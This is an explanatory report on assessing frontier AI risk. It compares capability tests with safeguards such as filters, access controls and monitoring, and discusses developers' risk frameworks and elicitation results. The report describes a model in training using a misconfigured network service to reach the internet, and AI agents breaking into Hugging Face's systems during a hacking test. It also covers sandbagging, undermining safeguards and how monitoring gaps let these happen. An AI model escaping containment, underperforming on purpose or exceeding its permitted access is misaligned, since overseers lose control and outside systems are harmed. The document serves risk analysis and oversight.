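# Capability Tests or Indirect Levers: Choosing How to Assess and Reduce AI Risk

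## What capability tests and indirect levers are

Companies that build advanced AI models have two broad ways to keep a dangerous ability from doing harm. They can test whether a model has the ability, and they can limit what people, or the model itself, can do with it. Both take staff and time, which are scarce close to a release. Suppose a developer is two weeks from releasing a new model. Quick automated tests show that the model answers difficult virology questions correctly, but nobody knows whether an untrained person could use the answers to do harm. The safety team can use the two weeks to study how beginners perform laboratory biology tasks with and without the model, or it can strengthen the filters that block dangerous requests and check more carefully who the customers are.

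Two weeks is a short time for the biology study. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, gives its testing times in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Automated tests run within a few days, or one to two weeks including the time staff need to check and write up the results. Tests with more manual work take one to two weeks. The deepest tests, which can include studies with human participants, can take several weeks. A developer that insists on the biology study will probably have to delay the release or settle for a smaller study.

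The biology study is a capability test, which is a structured test of whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Many authors call this a dangerous capability evaluation. The filters and identity checks are indirect levers, which leave a capability in the model but change how much harm it can do by acting on the circumstances around it. A lever that a developer has put in place is called a safeguard.

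### What goes into a capability test

Testers begin with a threat model, a step-by-step account of who could cause which harm with a model, and how. For biological weapons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on its most severe risks, divides the path into five stages: having the idea, acquiring the material, producing more of it, formulating it and releasing it. OpenAI's tests cover all five and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory processes. Testing every stage matters because a model that does poorly at one may still do well at another. In hacking, for example, the AI Security Institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area to the next.

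The threat model also informs the capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it meaningfully helps novices with a basic technical background create known threats. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering or synthesis process without human intervention once someone connects it to the equipment.

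The "High" threshold includes a comparison with the tools available in 2021, so a new model can count as dangerous even when a rival product already offers the same help. The same model would be rated less dangerous if it were compared with everything on the market today. The threshold sets no number for "meaningful" help, so the developer has to judge how much is too much.

No responsible laboratory can ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so testers use a proxy task, a safe or inexpensive task whose result stands in for a dangerous ability they cannot test directly. In biology, the proxy may be a set of questions about laboratory protocols, or work on a harmless organism. In cybersecurity, the AI Security Institute often uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find text hidden in a target computer system. A proxy's value depends on how closely it relates to the real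 harm, which the Institute checks with domain experts.

Elicitation means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do. A model that refuses every question about toxins will score badly on a toxicology test however much it knows. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses and gives it the best available scaffolding, software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. If the company plans to publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run and retrain it, the testers should retrain it too, since attackers could do the same. Even then, OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better techniques after release.

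The last term, uplift, is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already had. If 30 of 100 beginners complete a proxy task with the model and 20 of 100 complete it with a search engine alone, the uplift is ten percentage points. An explainer on safety evaluations from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) distinguishes whether a model is capable from whether it is useful to someone with bad intentions. A model may recite a protocol perfectly but provide no uplift because the protocol is easy to find online.

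Uplift is hard to measure because people differ. CSET cites a 2024 study by RAND, an American research institute, in which participants planned attacks and their own expertise was more likely to affect their success than access to a language model. The study used much weaker models than today's, but a small study can still easily mistake a difference between people for an effect of the model.

### Three kinds of lever

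An access control is a rule about who may use a model or one of its features. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical developer that verifies its users' identities so that someone banned for making suspicious requests cannot simply open another account. Developers can also reserve a risky feature for customers they have reason to trust.

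A deployment setting is a condition under which a model runs, such as its tools, permissions, internet access, or whether users may retrain it. OpenAI describes a strict setting in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company believes it should train its most advanced models without live internet access, and it has rebuilt its research systems to cut off that access.

Monitoring means watching a model's use or actions to detect and stop harm. A filter that rejects dangerous requests is part of the conditions under which the model runs, but its record of rejections can also be used for monitoring. The developer described by Clymer and colleagues uses its filters in both ways, and suspends and then bans users whose requests repeatedly trigger them.

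Which lever helps depends on where the danger comes from. OpenAI plans separately for a malicious user and for a misaligned model, which acts against its developer's intentions without anyone asking it to. Identity checks don't help with a model that causes trouble by itself during training, but restricted permissions and monitoring may.

### The chain of harm

Tests and levers act on different parts of the same sequence of events. For harm to come about through a model, someone has to try, get access, get past the safeguards, succeed with the model's help, and finish before anyone intervenes. As a formula:

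**Expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of getting access × chance of not being blocked × chance of succeeding with the model's help × chance of not being stopped in time × size of the harm**

Each chance applies to the attempts that got through the earlier steps. The formula is a more detailed version of a standard one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk as the product of three terms: how often something sets off a sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to run to the end, and how much harm follows. Splitting the second term into steps shows where a developer can act.

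As an invented example, suppose there are 200 attempted attacks a year, and the attackers get access to the model in half of them. The filters miss one attempt in five, which leaves 20. One in a hundred of these would succeed with the model's help, and half of those would go undetected until it was too late. That makes 0.1 completed attacks a year, or one every ten years. If each did $1 billion of damage, the expected harm would be $100 million a year. Filters that missed one attempt in ten would reduce that to $50 million.

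Some of that harm would have happened anyway. If the same 20 people had a success rate of 0.4% with the tools they already had, they would have caused $40 million of expected damage without the model, so the model's contribution is $60 million. Clymer and colleagues estimate the risk in a world without the AI assistant and subtract it from the risk with the safeguarded assistant in use. No filter on the model can stop someone it turns away from going ahead unaided.

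| Factor | What measures it | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Intelligence on attackers, past cases, expert estimates | Deterrence, for example through bans and reports to the police |
| Chance of getting access | Trials in which testers try to evade identity checks | Access controls |
| Chance of not being blocked | Trials in which testers try to get past filters and refusals | Filters and training the model to refuse |
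| Chance of succeeding with the model's help | Capability tests, above all uplift studies | Deployment settings such as tools, permissions and retraining |
| Chance of not being stopped in time | Drills and records of how fast staff responded | Monitoring, with people able to act on alerts |
| Size of the harm | Past cases and expert estimates | Mostly measures outside the developer's control, such as preparation for epidemics |

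A capability test is mainly relevant to one of the six rows. Its result can also matter for others, since a more capable model may attract more attackers or let them reach larger targets. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. A developer that tested only whether attacks succeed would have missed part of the effect.

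These figures are structured guesses. Nine human experts gave estimates for one of the scenarios, and language models role-playing experts supplied estimates in large numbers. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Their work supports the more modest point that AI can act on several links of the chain at once.

A lever can also affect more than one factor. An identity check may discourage people from trying at all, which lowers the first factor as well as the second. A filter that attackers eventually beat still takes them time to get past, and it can do some good if the delay makes enough people give up. This delay is central to Clymer and colleagues' calculation, which compares the hours a novice would need, including those spent evading safeguards, with the hours a novice is likely to be willing to spend.

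### Measuring and intervening

The stronger filters reduce the risk, whereas the biology study only changes the estimate of it. Suppose the study puts the chance of success at 0.2%, where the developer had assumed 1%. The estimate of expected harm falls from $100 million to $20 million, but nobody is any safer, because the risk was $20 million all along. If the study had found 5%, the estimate would have risen to $500 million, again with no change in the danger. A capability test lowers risk only if people act on the result, for example by delaying the release, restricting the model or spending more on filters.

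Filters lower the risk whether or not anyone has measured it, but without a test the developer doesn't know by how much. An untested filter that the developer believes misses one attempt in five might miss four in five, and then the expected harm in the example would be $400 million. To find out, the developer has to run a safeguard evaluation, which tests how well a safeguard works rather than what the model can do. In Clymer and colleagues' version, a team of people with an incentive to beat the safeguards works through a list of harmful requests while the developer records how long they take. A developer can easily use a filter as an intervention without running the evaluation that measures its effect.

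The distinction is common in risk management. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats risk analysis, which includes tests of what models can do, separately from risk mitigation, which includes access controls and monitoring.

Monitoring can both assess and reduce risk. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September 2026 an OpenAI model in training exploited a misconfigured network service and reached the live internet. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing it three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. OpenAI learned that its containment had a hole and that the model would use it, early enough to step in. However, the alert did not prevent the breach, and it depended on the model doing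 something. A log without alerts is much weaker evidence, because it may mean only that no model has attempted a breach.

Since 2023 many developers have adopted "if-then" policies, which require them to apply certain safeguards or stop if a test shows that a model has reached a capability threshold. A typical policy commits the developer to tighter security, limits on use and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that helped to originate the idea, dates the first such policy to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies, nine of them with explicit capability thresholds. Murray and colleagues object, in their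 study of cyberattacks, that these policies measure capability but never the risk itself, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are enough. The policies also assume that the test result comes first, but in 2025 and 2026 it often did not. Several developers applied safeguards because their tests could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI did so in August 2026 with a model called Astra while it was still evaluating the model's hacking ability, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports.

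## Choosing which risks to test for

Nobody can test a model for every harm it might do. Each test takes days or weeks and covers only the harm its designers had in mind, so a developer has to choose which harms to test for before running any tests. A company that tests only for help with biological weapons may release a model that is very good at hacking without having measured that ability.

### From a list of harms to a test

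The developer can start by listing the harms it worries about and writing a threat model for each. It then looks for the step where people who attempt the harm today usually fail, and asks whether a model could get them past it. If so, the developer tests the model on that step.

A model can do little about some obstacles, such as a lack of uranium. OpenAI notes that basic information about nuclear weapons design is public, but that a working weapon also takes classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment. In biology, a beginner may get stuck for lack of skill, for example when a laboratory procedure fails and they can't tell why. A model may well be able to help with that.

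Suppose a gang extorts hospitals by locking their computers. It sends deceptive emails until an employee lets it into the hospital's network, moves from that employee's computer to the servers that hold patient records and backups, locks them, and demands a ransom. The gang gets into 20 networks a year. Only one member has the skill to reach the servers, and she can work on ten networks a year, at about five weeks each. She succeeds one time in five, so the gang locks the servers of two hospitals a year.

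If a model wrote better emails and doubled the number of networks the gang got into, the expert would still have time for only ten of the 40, and the gang would still lock two hospitals. If instead the emails stayed the same but the model could do the expert's job as well as she does, the gang could work on all 20 networks and would lock four hospitals. The developer should therefore test whether the model can get from an office computer to a protected server, for example in a simulated hospital network. A test of email writing would be easier to run, but the developer would learn little from it alone about how many hospitals the gang could lock.

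OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in cybersecurity follows the same reasoning. A model meets it if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

However, looking for a single bottleneck can lead a developer to overlook other factors. The emails matter a great deal once the main obstacle is gone, because a model that improved both the emails and the work inside the network would let the gang lock eight hospitals. Similarly, Murray and colleagues found in their study of cyberattacks that no single factor accounted for most of the increase in risk. A developer whose model gets past the first obstacle should return to the threat model and look for the next one.

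A threat model also has to specify the attacker, which could be the AI model itself. OpenAI warns that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act for long periods without direction could get around the technical restrictions that contain it. Such a model would need many of the same skills as a criminal gang, so one capability test can inform both threat models, although the safeguards would differ.

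### OpenAI's five criteria

A developer that follows this procedure will probably have more threat models than it can test. Since April 2025, OpenAI has used five criteria, based partly on a Meta policy, to decide which capabilities to track most closely. The table applies these criteria to the hospital example.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | The hospital gang |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path by which frontier AI could lead to severe harm | There is a clear path to harm, but its severity is in doubt |
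| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Met, if the simulated network is realistic |
| Severe | A plausible threat model that would cause severe harm | Not met by one gang |
| Net new | An outcome that existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not produce at that scale, by that attacker or at that cost | Met, if the gang could not otherwise attack so many hospitals with one expert |
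| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists | Met, since a locked hospital has trouble treating patients immediately |

Severity is the hardest of these for the gang's attacks to meet. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. If each locked hospital costs $20 million, eight cost $160 million, and it would take 10,000 to reach $200 billion. To justify tracking the risk, the developer would need a different threat model, such as an attack through software that thousands of hospitals share. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

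A capability whose risk meets all five criteria becomes a Tracked Category. The three Tracked Categories are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the model itself more capable. OpenAI measures these capabilities for every release the framework covers and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold.

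Research Categories are for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet the criteria. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for them and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. The 2025 framework has five:

- carrying out long tasks, such as a cyberattack, without human direction
- sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test
- surviving, copying itself and acquiring resources independently
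- undermining the safeguards placed on the model
- helping to create nuclear or radiological threats

A risk's category determines which safeguards a test result triggers. If a model reaches "High" in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires stronger security, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. A model could therefore reach "High" in AI self-improvement, fall just short of it in cybersecurity, and go into wide internal use without triggering them. OpenAI partly covers this gap in its Research Categories. As a possible response to models that can act on their own for long periods, it lists requiring a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that reaches "High"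 in any Tracked Category.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says recent progress calls for an approach that goes beyond the current version. The company's *Safety* news page lists no new version in its announcements from October and early November 2026.

### How the companies' lists differ

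Anthropic changed its list of risks in February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund describe the changes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic added "high-stakes sabotage", the risk that a model with wide access to sensitive assets could manipulate how its successors are trained or used. It split chemical and biological weapons into novel and non-novel ones. It removed radiological and nuclear risks. It also removed its references to cyber operations, which had been under "active assessment" but had never been a formal category. Anthropic gives no reason for the removals in the policy. Williams and Freund suggest that it may now think these risks are unlikely to lead to catastrophe.

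In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list. This is a model's ability to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, where this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. It also extended its framework to misaligned models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

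These differences can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. A model that is exceptionally good at hacking but has no other dangerous ability could reach "Critical" under OpenAI's 2025 framework, which calls for halting development at that level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's February 2026 policy has no threshold for hacking, so under that policy the ability would matter only if it contributed to a listed risk such as sabotage. Anthropic has a separate document for its legal obligations, so the lack of a threshold doesn't mean that the company ignores hacking.

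Two companies can also list the same risk but set different thresholds for it. OpenAI treats a model as "High" in self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. Anthropic's 2026 threshold is much higher. A model has to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. After readers found this ambiguous, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. A model that made every researcher much more productive could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

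Anthropic used to have a lower threshold, which a model would reach if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but added that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the threshold. A later model could do the work of every entry-level researcher at Anthropic and still fall below the new one. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic also dropped its commitment to explain how it had dealt with the risks of any model that crossed the old threshold, although its new risk reports may contain some of the same analysis.

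If a model crossed one of the old thresholds, Anthropic could be obliged to adopt very costly safeguards or even to pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare that the model had crossed it. Anthropic used this argument to justify the rewrite. It has kept adjusting the thresholds since then, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to those for both automated AI research and novel weapons. Anyone comparing verdicts from different months needs to check which threshold was in force.

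### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, included persuasion as a risk category, but the April 2025 version dropped it. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI will instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (the document on how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse, including influence operations.

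In the framework itself, OpenAI gives two main reasons for excluding persuasion. First, it believes that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. It cites its support for state laws on labelling AI-generated content and its work with C2PA, an industry group that develops ways to show where content came from. Second, it says persuasion does not meet the criteria for inclusion, because the framework covers only severe harm as OpenAI defines it.

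OpenAI does not go through the five criteria one by one, but the severity threshold is probably the main obstacle. It would be hard to trace thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, to a campaign that changed people's minds. The fifth criterion is also a problem, since opinions often shift slowly and opponents may have time to respond. But a country can't easily rerun an election after voters learn that a campaign deceived them. The "net new" criterion is also debatable. Propaganda is much older than AI, but OpenAI's wording covers outcomes that are new in scale, cost or who can cause them.

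*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary, criticized the decision at the time. It accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but argues that OpenAI is still responsible for its own part. It also objects that OpenAI did not even make persuasion a Research Category, so the framework does not commit the company to developing a threat model or better tests. This second objection is hard to answer, because OpenAI created Research Categories for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria, and persuasion seems to fit that description at least as well as some of the capabilities OpenAI included.

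### What European rules changed

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice names harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Code helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to comply with the Act and a similar law in California. The framework covers all four risks, so manipulation is back on one of the company's lists. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including through influence operations and election interference.

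The new document also sets a much lower threshold for harm. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. If an attack through a shared supplier locked the systems of 100 hospitals and cost each one $20 million, the damage would be $2 billion. That would count as a systemic risk, although it is about 1% of the $200 billion that the Preparedness Framework might require. Both policies are in force at OpenAI, and OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

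OpenAI treats manipulation less thoroughly than the other three risks. For each of the other three, it describes three tiers of capability and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The top two tiers for hacking closely match the "High" and "Critical" thresholds of the older framework. OpenAI sets no tiers for manipulation and describes its approach as exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release is often a better way to deal with influence operations than testing before release.

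There is a good case for this, because an influence operation depends on fake accounts, audiences and timing, which a test of a model's eloquence doesn't measure. Investigators who watch how people use the model can sometimes see the whole campaign. But they can see it only once it has begun, so monitoring gives OpenAI no result before release that could justify a delay. The company promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, which it judges partly by reviewing the tiers. Manipulation is on the list because of the Code, but it has no tiers, and OpenAI's policy doesn't specify what finding would stop a release.

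### Whether a risk has to be measurable

A more general objection to OpenAI's second criterion is that a company that tracks only what it can measure will favour risks that are easy to score over risks that are large. For example, a company can score a model on a set of questions about viruses within days, but nobody has an equally good test of whether a model would work against its developer over several months.

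OpenAI's categories give this objection some support. OpenAI says it left long-range autonomy and independent replication out of the Tracked Categories because their threat models were not mature enough. The ability to undermine safeguards is also a Research Category. All three abilities would let a model cause harm by itself, so the criteria leave OpenAI with fewer firm commitments about misaligned models than about malicious users. The newer framework has tiers for loss of control, but OpenAI describes them as exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. Nuclear weapons are a less clear case. OpenAI says outsiders can't fully study their development without classified information, which is a measurement problem, but the physical barriers are a separate reason to give them lower priority.

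Defenders of the criterion can reply that a threshold has no effect if nobody can measure whether a model has reached it. For example, a company may promise to stop when its model becomes able to deceive its overseers. If no test can show that this has happened, the promise won't make the company stop, and it may do harm by giving the impression of protection. Anthropic's experience with Claude Opus 4.6 supports this reply to some extent. As its tests became less conclusive, the decision depended more on the judgement of people whose company wanted to release the model.

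The reply is right about thresholds, but a developer can act before a model crosses one. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Opus 4.6 while maintaining that the model had not crossed the relevant threshold. Anthropic only had to establish that the new model was clearly more capable than the old one, which is much easier than establishing whether a model could replace a researcher. OpenAI has a similar idea for sandbagging. If it can't get a model to show its full ability, it may use a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored.

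If a risk is hard to measure, the developer should therefore choose a different tool rather than leave the risk off the list. A capability threshold makes sense for a severe risk that testers can measure. For a severe risk they can't measure, the developer can restrict what the model has access to, or require a review whenever a model is more capable than the last one. OpenAI's criteria mix up the choice of tool with the choice of which risks to address, because a capability that fails on measurability alone also loses the company's commitment to prepare safeguards for it. The framework would be stronger if OpenAI first decided which risks were serious and then asked which of them it could test for.

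### Threats that nobody has listed

A list of risks can include only those its writers thought of. Anthropic makes this explicit in its August 2026 report, where its argument about misaligned models rests on eight claims, including that its threat modelling is sufficient. One limitation listed in the report is that as models get larger, their relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly.

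A company can foresee a kind of harm and still be wrong about where it will occur. OpenAI's 2025 framework had described models that get around their restrictions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI later explained that it had focused its monitoring on models used inside the company and on its most advanced training runs, which it had considered riskiest. It had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. After the incident, it extended monitoring to all training with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results, and to all evaluations, wherever these involved tools and models above a certain level of capability.

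Developers can reduce this problem by revisiting the list at set times and after surprises. OpenAI says its risk assessments draw on incident investigations, monitoring after release and outside research as well as tests. Its older framework also calls for a new assessment when a significant change, such as letting users retrain a model, makes the existing one outdated. Such a change can create a path to harm that developers had no reason to include in the original threat models.

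More capability tests are unlikely to help much with threats nobody has thought of, because someone has to decide what to test for. Some levers depend less on foresight. Cutting off a model's internet access blocks any harm that requires that access. Developers can also monitor for any unauthorised access or destructive action, as OpenAI does with its new system, without knowing why a model might attempt it. But only broad levers have this advantage. A filter trained to recognise questions about dangerous viruses is as narrow as a test about them, and it will miss threats it wasn't designed to detect.

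## Choosing the test and reading its result

Once a developer knows which step of a threat model to test, it has to decide how to test it. In the hospital example, the developer could give the model a few hundred questions about network security and get a score the next day. It could also give the model one hard task from the expert's job, let the model attack a simulated hospital network, or recruit people with little hacking skill and see how far they get with the model's help. These options differ greatly in cost, and the cheaper ones leave more doubt about what would happen in a real attack.

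### Four kinds of test

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on industry practice by the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, describes three approaches. A relative capability assessment compares a new model's scores with those of an older model whose risk the developer has already judged. A bottleneck assessment tests a skill that experts believe most attackers lack. A threat simulation assessment covers a large part of an attack from start to finish. The Forum counts both automated attacks on test software and trials with human participants as threat simulations, but they measure different things, so the table lists them separately.

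| Test | Typical form | Time | What a low score supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated question set | Software marks the model's answers to hundreds of questions | Days | The new model is no more dangerous than an older one that scored higher | Knowledge may not carry over into practice |
| Test of a known bottleneck | The model attempts a task that only experts can usually do | A few days to a couple of weeks | The obstacle still holds attackers back | Experts may have picked the wrong obstacle |
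| Simulated attack | The model attacks a test network without human help | Depends mostly on how long the network takes to build | The model can't carry out that attack alone under those conditions | A real target differs from the copy |
| Trial with human participants | Beginners attempt a proxy task with and without the model | Several weeks or more | The model adds little to what people can already do | The trial is expensive, and small effects are hard to detect |

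A question set works well as long as the new model is weaker than the old one. If the developer released the old model without safeguards and the new one scores lower on every relevant test, there is little reason to do more. If safeguards made the old model safe, the developer can argue that the new one is about equally capable and will have the same safeguards. Neither argument works once the new model scores higher. The comparison can also fail if the new model has an ability that the old tests don't cover. For example, a model that can look at photographs of a failed experiment may help a beginner more than its score on written questions suggests.

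A bottleneck test depends on the threat model being right. If the hospital gang needs a second expert to attack more hospitals, a model that can't do the expert's job won't enable more attacks. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that a model that fails at one supposed bottleneck, such as thinking up new biological threats, may still help attackers in ways nobody tested. Attackers can also combine models. If one is good at planning and another at carrying out plans, each could fail a test that the two would pass together.

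The main advantage of a simulation is that the developer doesn't need to know in advance which step is the hardest. But participants in a laboratory trial receive a clear goal, a working laboratory and the materials, all of which a real attacker would have to arrange. Their success rate may therefore be much higher than an attacker's, so the uplift is the more informative figure.

The Forum considers human trials too expensive to run for every model and suggests running them occasionally to measure the general level of risk. This seems the best use of a limited budget, because a trial can also help developers interpret the cheaper tests. Suppose a model gives beginners almost no help in a trial and scores 55% on a set of troubleshooting questions. The developer then has some grounds for treating 55% as a low-risk score for later models, at least until one works in a very different way.

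### When to move to a more expensive test

OpenAI's April 2025 framework tests models in two stages. Every model it covers first goes through Scalable Evaluations, which are automated tests of proxies for the dangerous capability. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI fixes in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, receives the results and can decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold, has not crossed it, or needs a Deep Dive. Deep Dives include laboratory studies, tests by outside organisations, and attempts by human experts to get harmful help from the model.

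If the automated scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model has neither "High" nor "Critical" capability and recommend nothing further, without ordering a Deep Dive. Automated tests can therefore be the only tests a model gets, and a threshold that is too high could let a dangerous model through. A threshold that is too low leads the company to run an unnecessary Deep Dive, which does much less harm, so the thresholds should be set low. The Forum reasons similarly that developers may prefer to send too many models for further testing.

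For example, suppose that human experts answer 60% of a set of 100 questions correctly, the developer sets its indicative threshold at 50%, and the model scores 45%. With 100 questions, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the developer shouldn't treat 45% as a pass, because the model might score 55% on a longer set of similar questions. With 400 questions, the margin would shrink to about five points, and the top of the range would be about 50%, which is still at the threshold. Adding questions is easy, but it reduces only the error that comes from the choice of questions. It doesn't help if the questions are a poor proxy for the capability or the testers used the model badly.

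A score close to the threshold is one reason to move to a more expensive test. The Frontier Model Forum gives several others:

- the model has improved by much more than earlier models did
- it has gained a new kind of ability, such as using a computer, that could remove an obstacle for attackers
- a set amount of time has passed, or scores have risen by a set amount, since the last thorough assessment
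- the model scores unexpectedly low, which may mean that the test is broken or that the model is deliberately underperforming

Developers whose models are well behind the best can usually stop at the first stage. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for such companies, starts with low-cost tests for this reason.

The threat model also affects how early the tests have to happen. Criminals with few resources can't do much with a model until it is widely available, so tests for that risk can wait until shortly before release. A model that might act against its developer, or that a foreign government might steal, is already a danger inside the company. In November 2026, OpenAI described a process with one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release.

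### How much effort to put into elicitation

The same model can look harmless or dangerous depending on how testers use it, so testers need a standard for how much elicitation is enough. OpenAI's standard is that tests should approximate the full capability that the attacker in the threat model could extract. The Frontier Model Forum likewise asks how much a realistic attacker would invest and which techniques they would have available.

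A beginner with an ordinary subscription might use public tools and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. A criminal group could write its own software around the model and run it thousands of times. A state that had stolen the model's weights could retrain it on examples of the harmful task. Testers who only typed questions into a chat window would learn something about what the beginner could do with the model, but very little about what the state could do.

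A test's result also depends on how many attempts the model gets. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 5% chance per attempt, that gives 40% over ten attempts and 92% over fifty. Someone looking for a flaw in a program can benefit from repeated attempts because they can run the program on their own computer and see at once which attempt worked, but a gang inside a live hospital network may set off an alarm on the second attempt. Testers should therefore base the number of attempts they allow on the threat model.

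A case from 2024 shows how much a score can change when only the elicitation changes. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 included tests on buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold. An attacker can exploit this flaw to change how the program behaves. Meta's researchers gave each model the program's source code and asked for one input that would exploit the flaw. The model had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. The models did badly, and the researchers concluded that the models were unlikely to disrupt attack and defence in this area.

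Glazunov and Brand (2024), security researchers at Google's Project Zero, thought the set-up was unrealistic, since human experts find such flaws by forming a guess, testing it and correcting it. They let the models reason at length, read the code piece by piece, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Software checked every solution. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. The table gives average scores on the buffer-overflow tests, where 1.00 is perfect.

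| Set-up | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's original result | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Original prompt, one attempt, repeated by Glazunov and Brand | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Original prompt, 20 attempts | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Reasoning and tools, one attempt | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| Reasoning and tools, ten attempts | 0.12 | 1.00 |

The scores include partial credit, so it is only roughly right to say, as people often do, that GPT-4 Turbo went from exploiting 5% of the flaws to 71% and then all of them. A model got half marks for an input of the right length, and every success that Glazunov and Brand saw with the original prompt earned only those half marks. More guessing alone would probably have levelled off at around 0.50.

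The older model barely improved with the tools. The two models looked almost equally weak with the original prompt, and only the better set-up revealed how much more capable GPT-4 Turbo was. A developer making a relative assessment with the original prompt would therefore have concluded that the new model was hardly more dangerous than the old one. Poor elicitation can hide a jump in capability even when testers treat every model the same way.

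Small details in the prompt also mattered. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence to explain that the model had to exploit a memory flaw, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

Better elicitation can also produce a score that is too high. On a second set of tests, about more advanced memory flaws, GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.76 with tools and 20 attempts. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that some of the programs contained an unintended and much easier way to make them crash. After they removed it, the score fell to 0.55. They were also cautious about the rest of their results, because every test program contained a flaw and the models knew how to send it input, whereas much of a real researcher's work is finding the right place to look.

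### A laboratory trial with beginners

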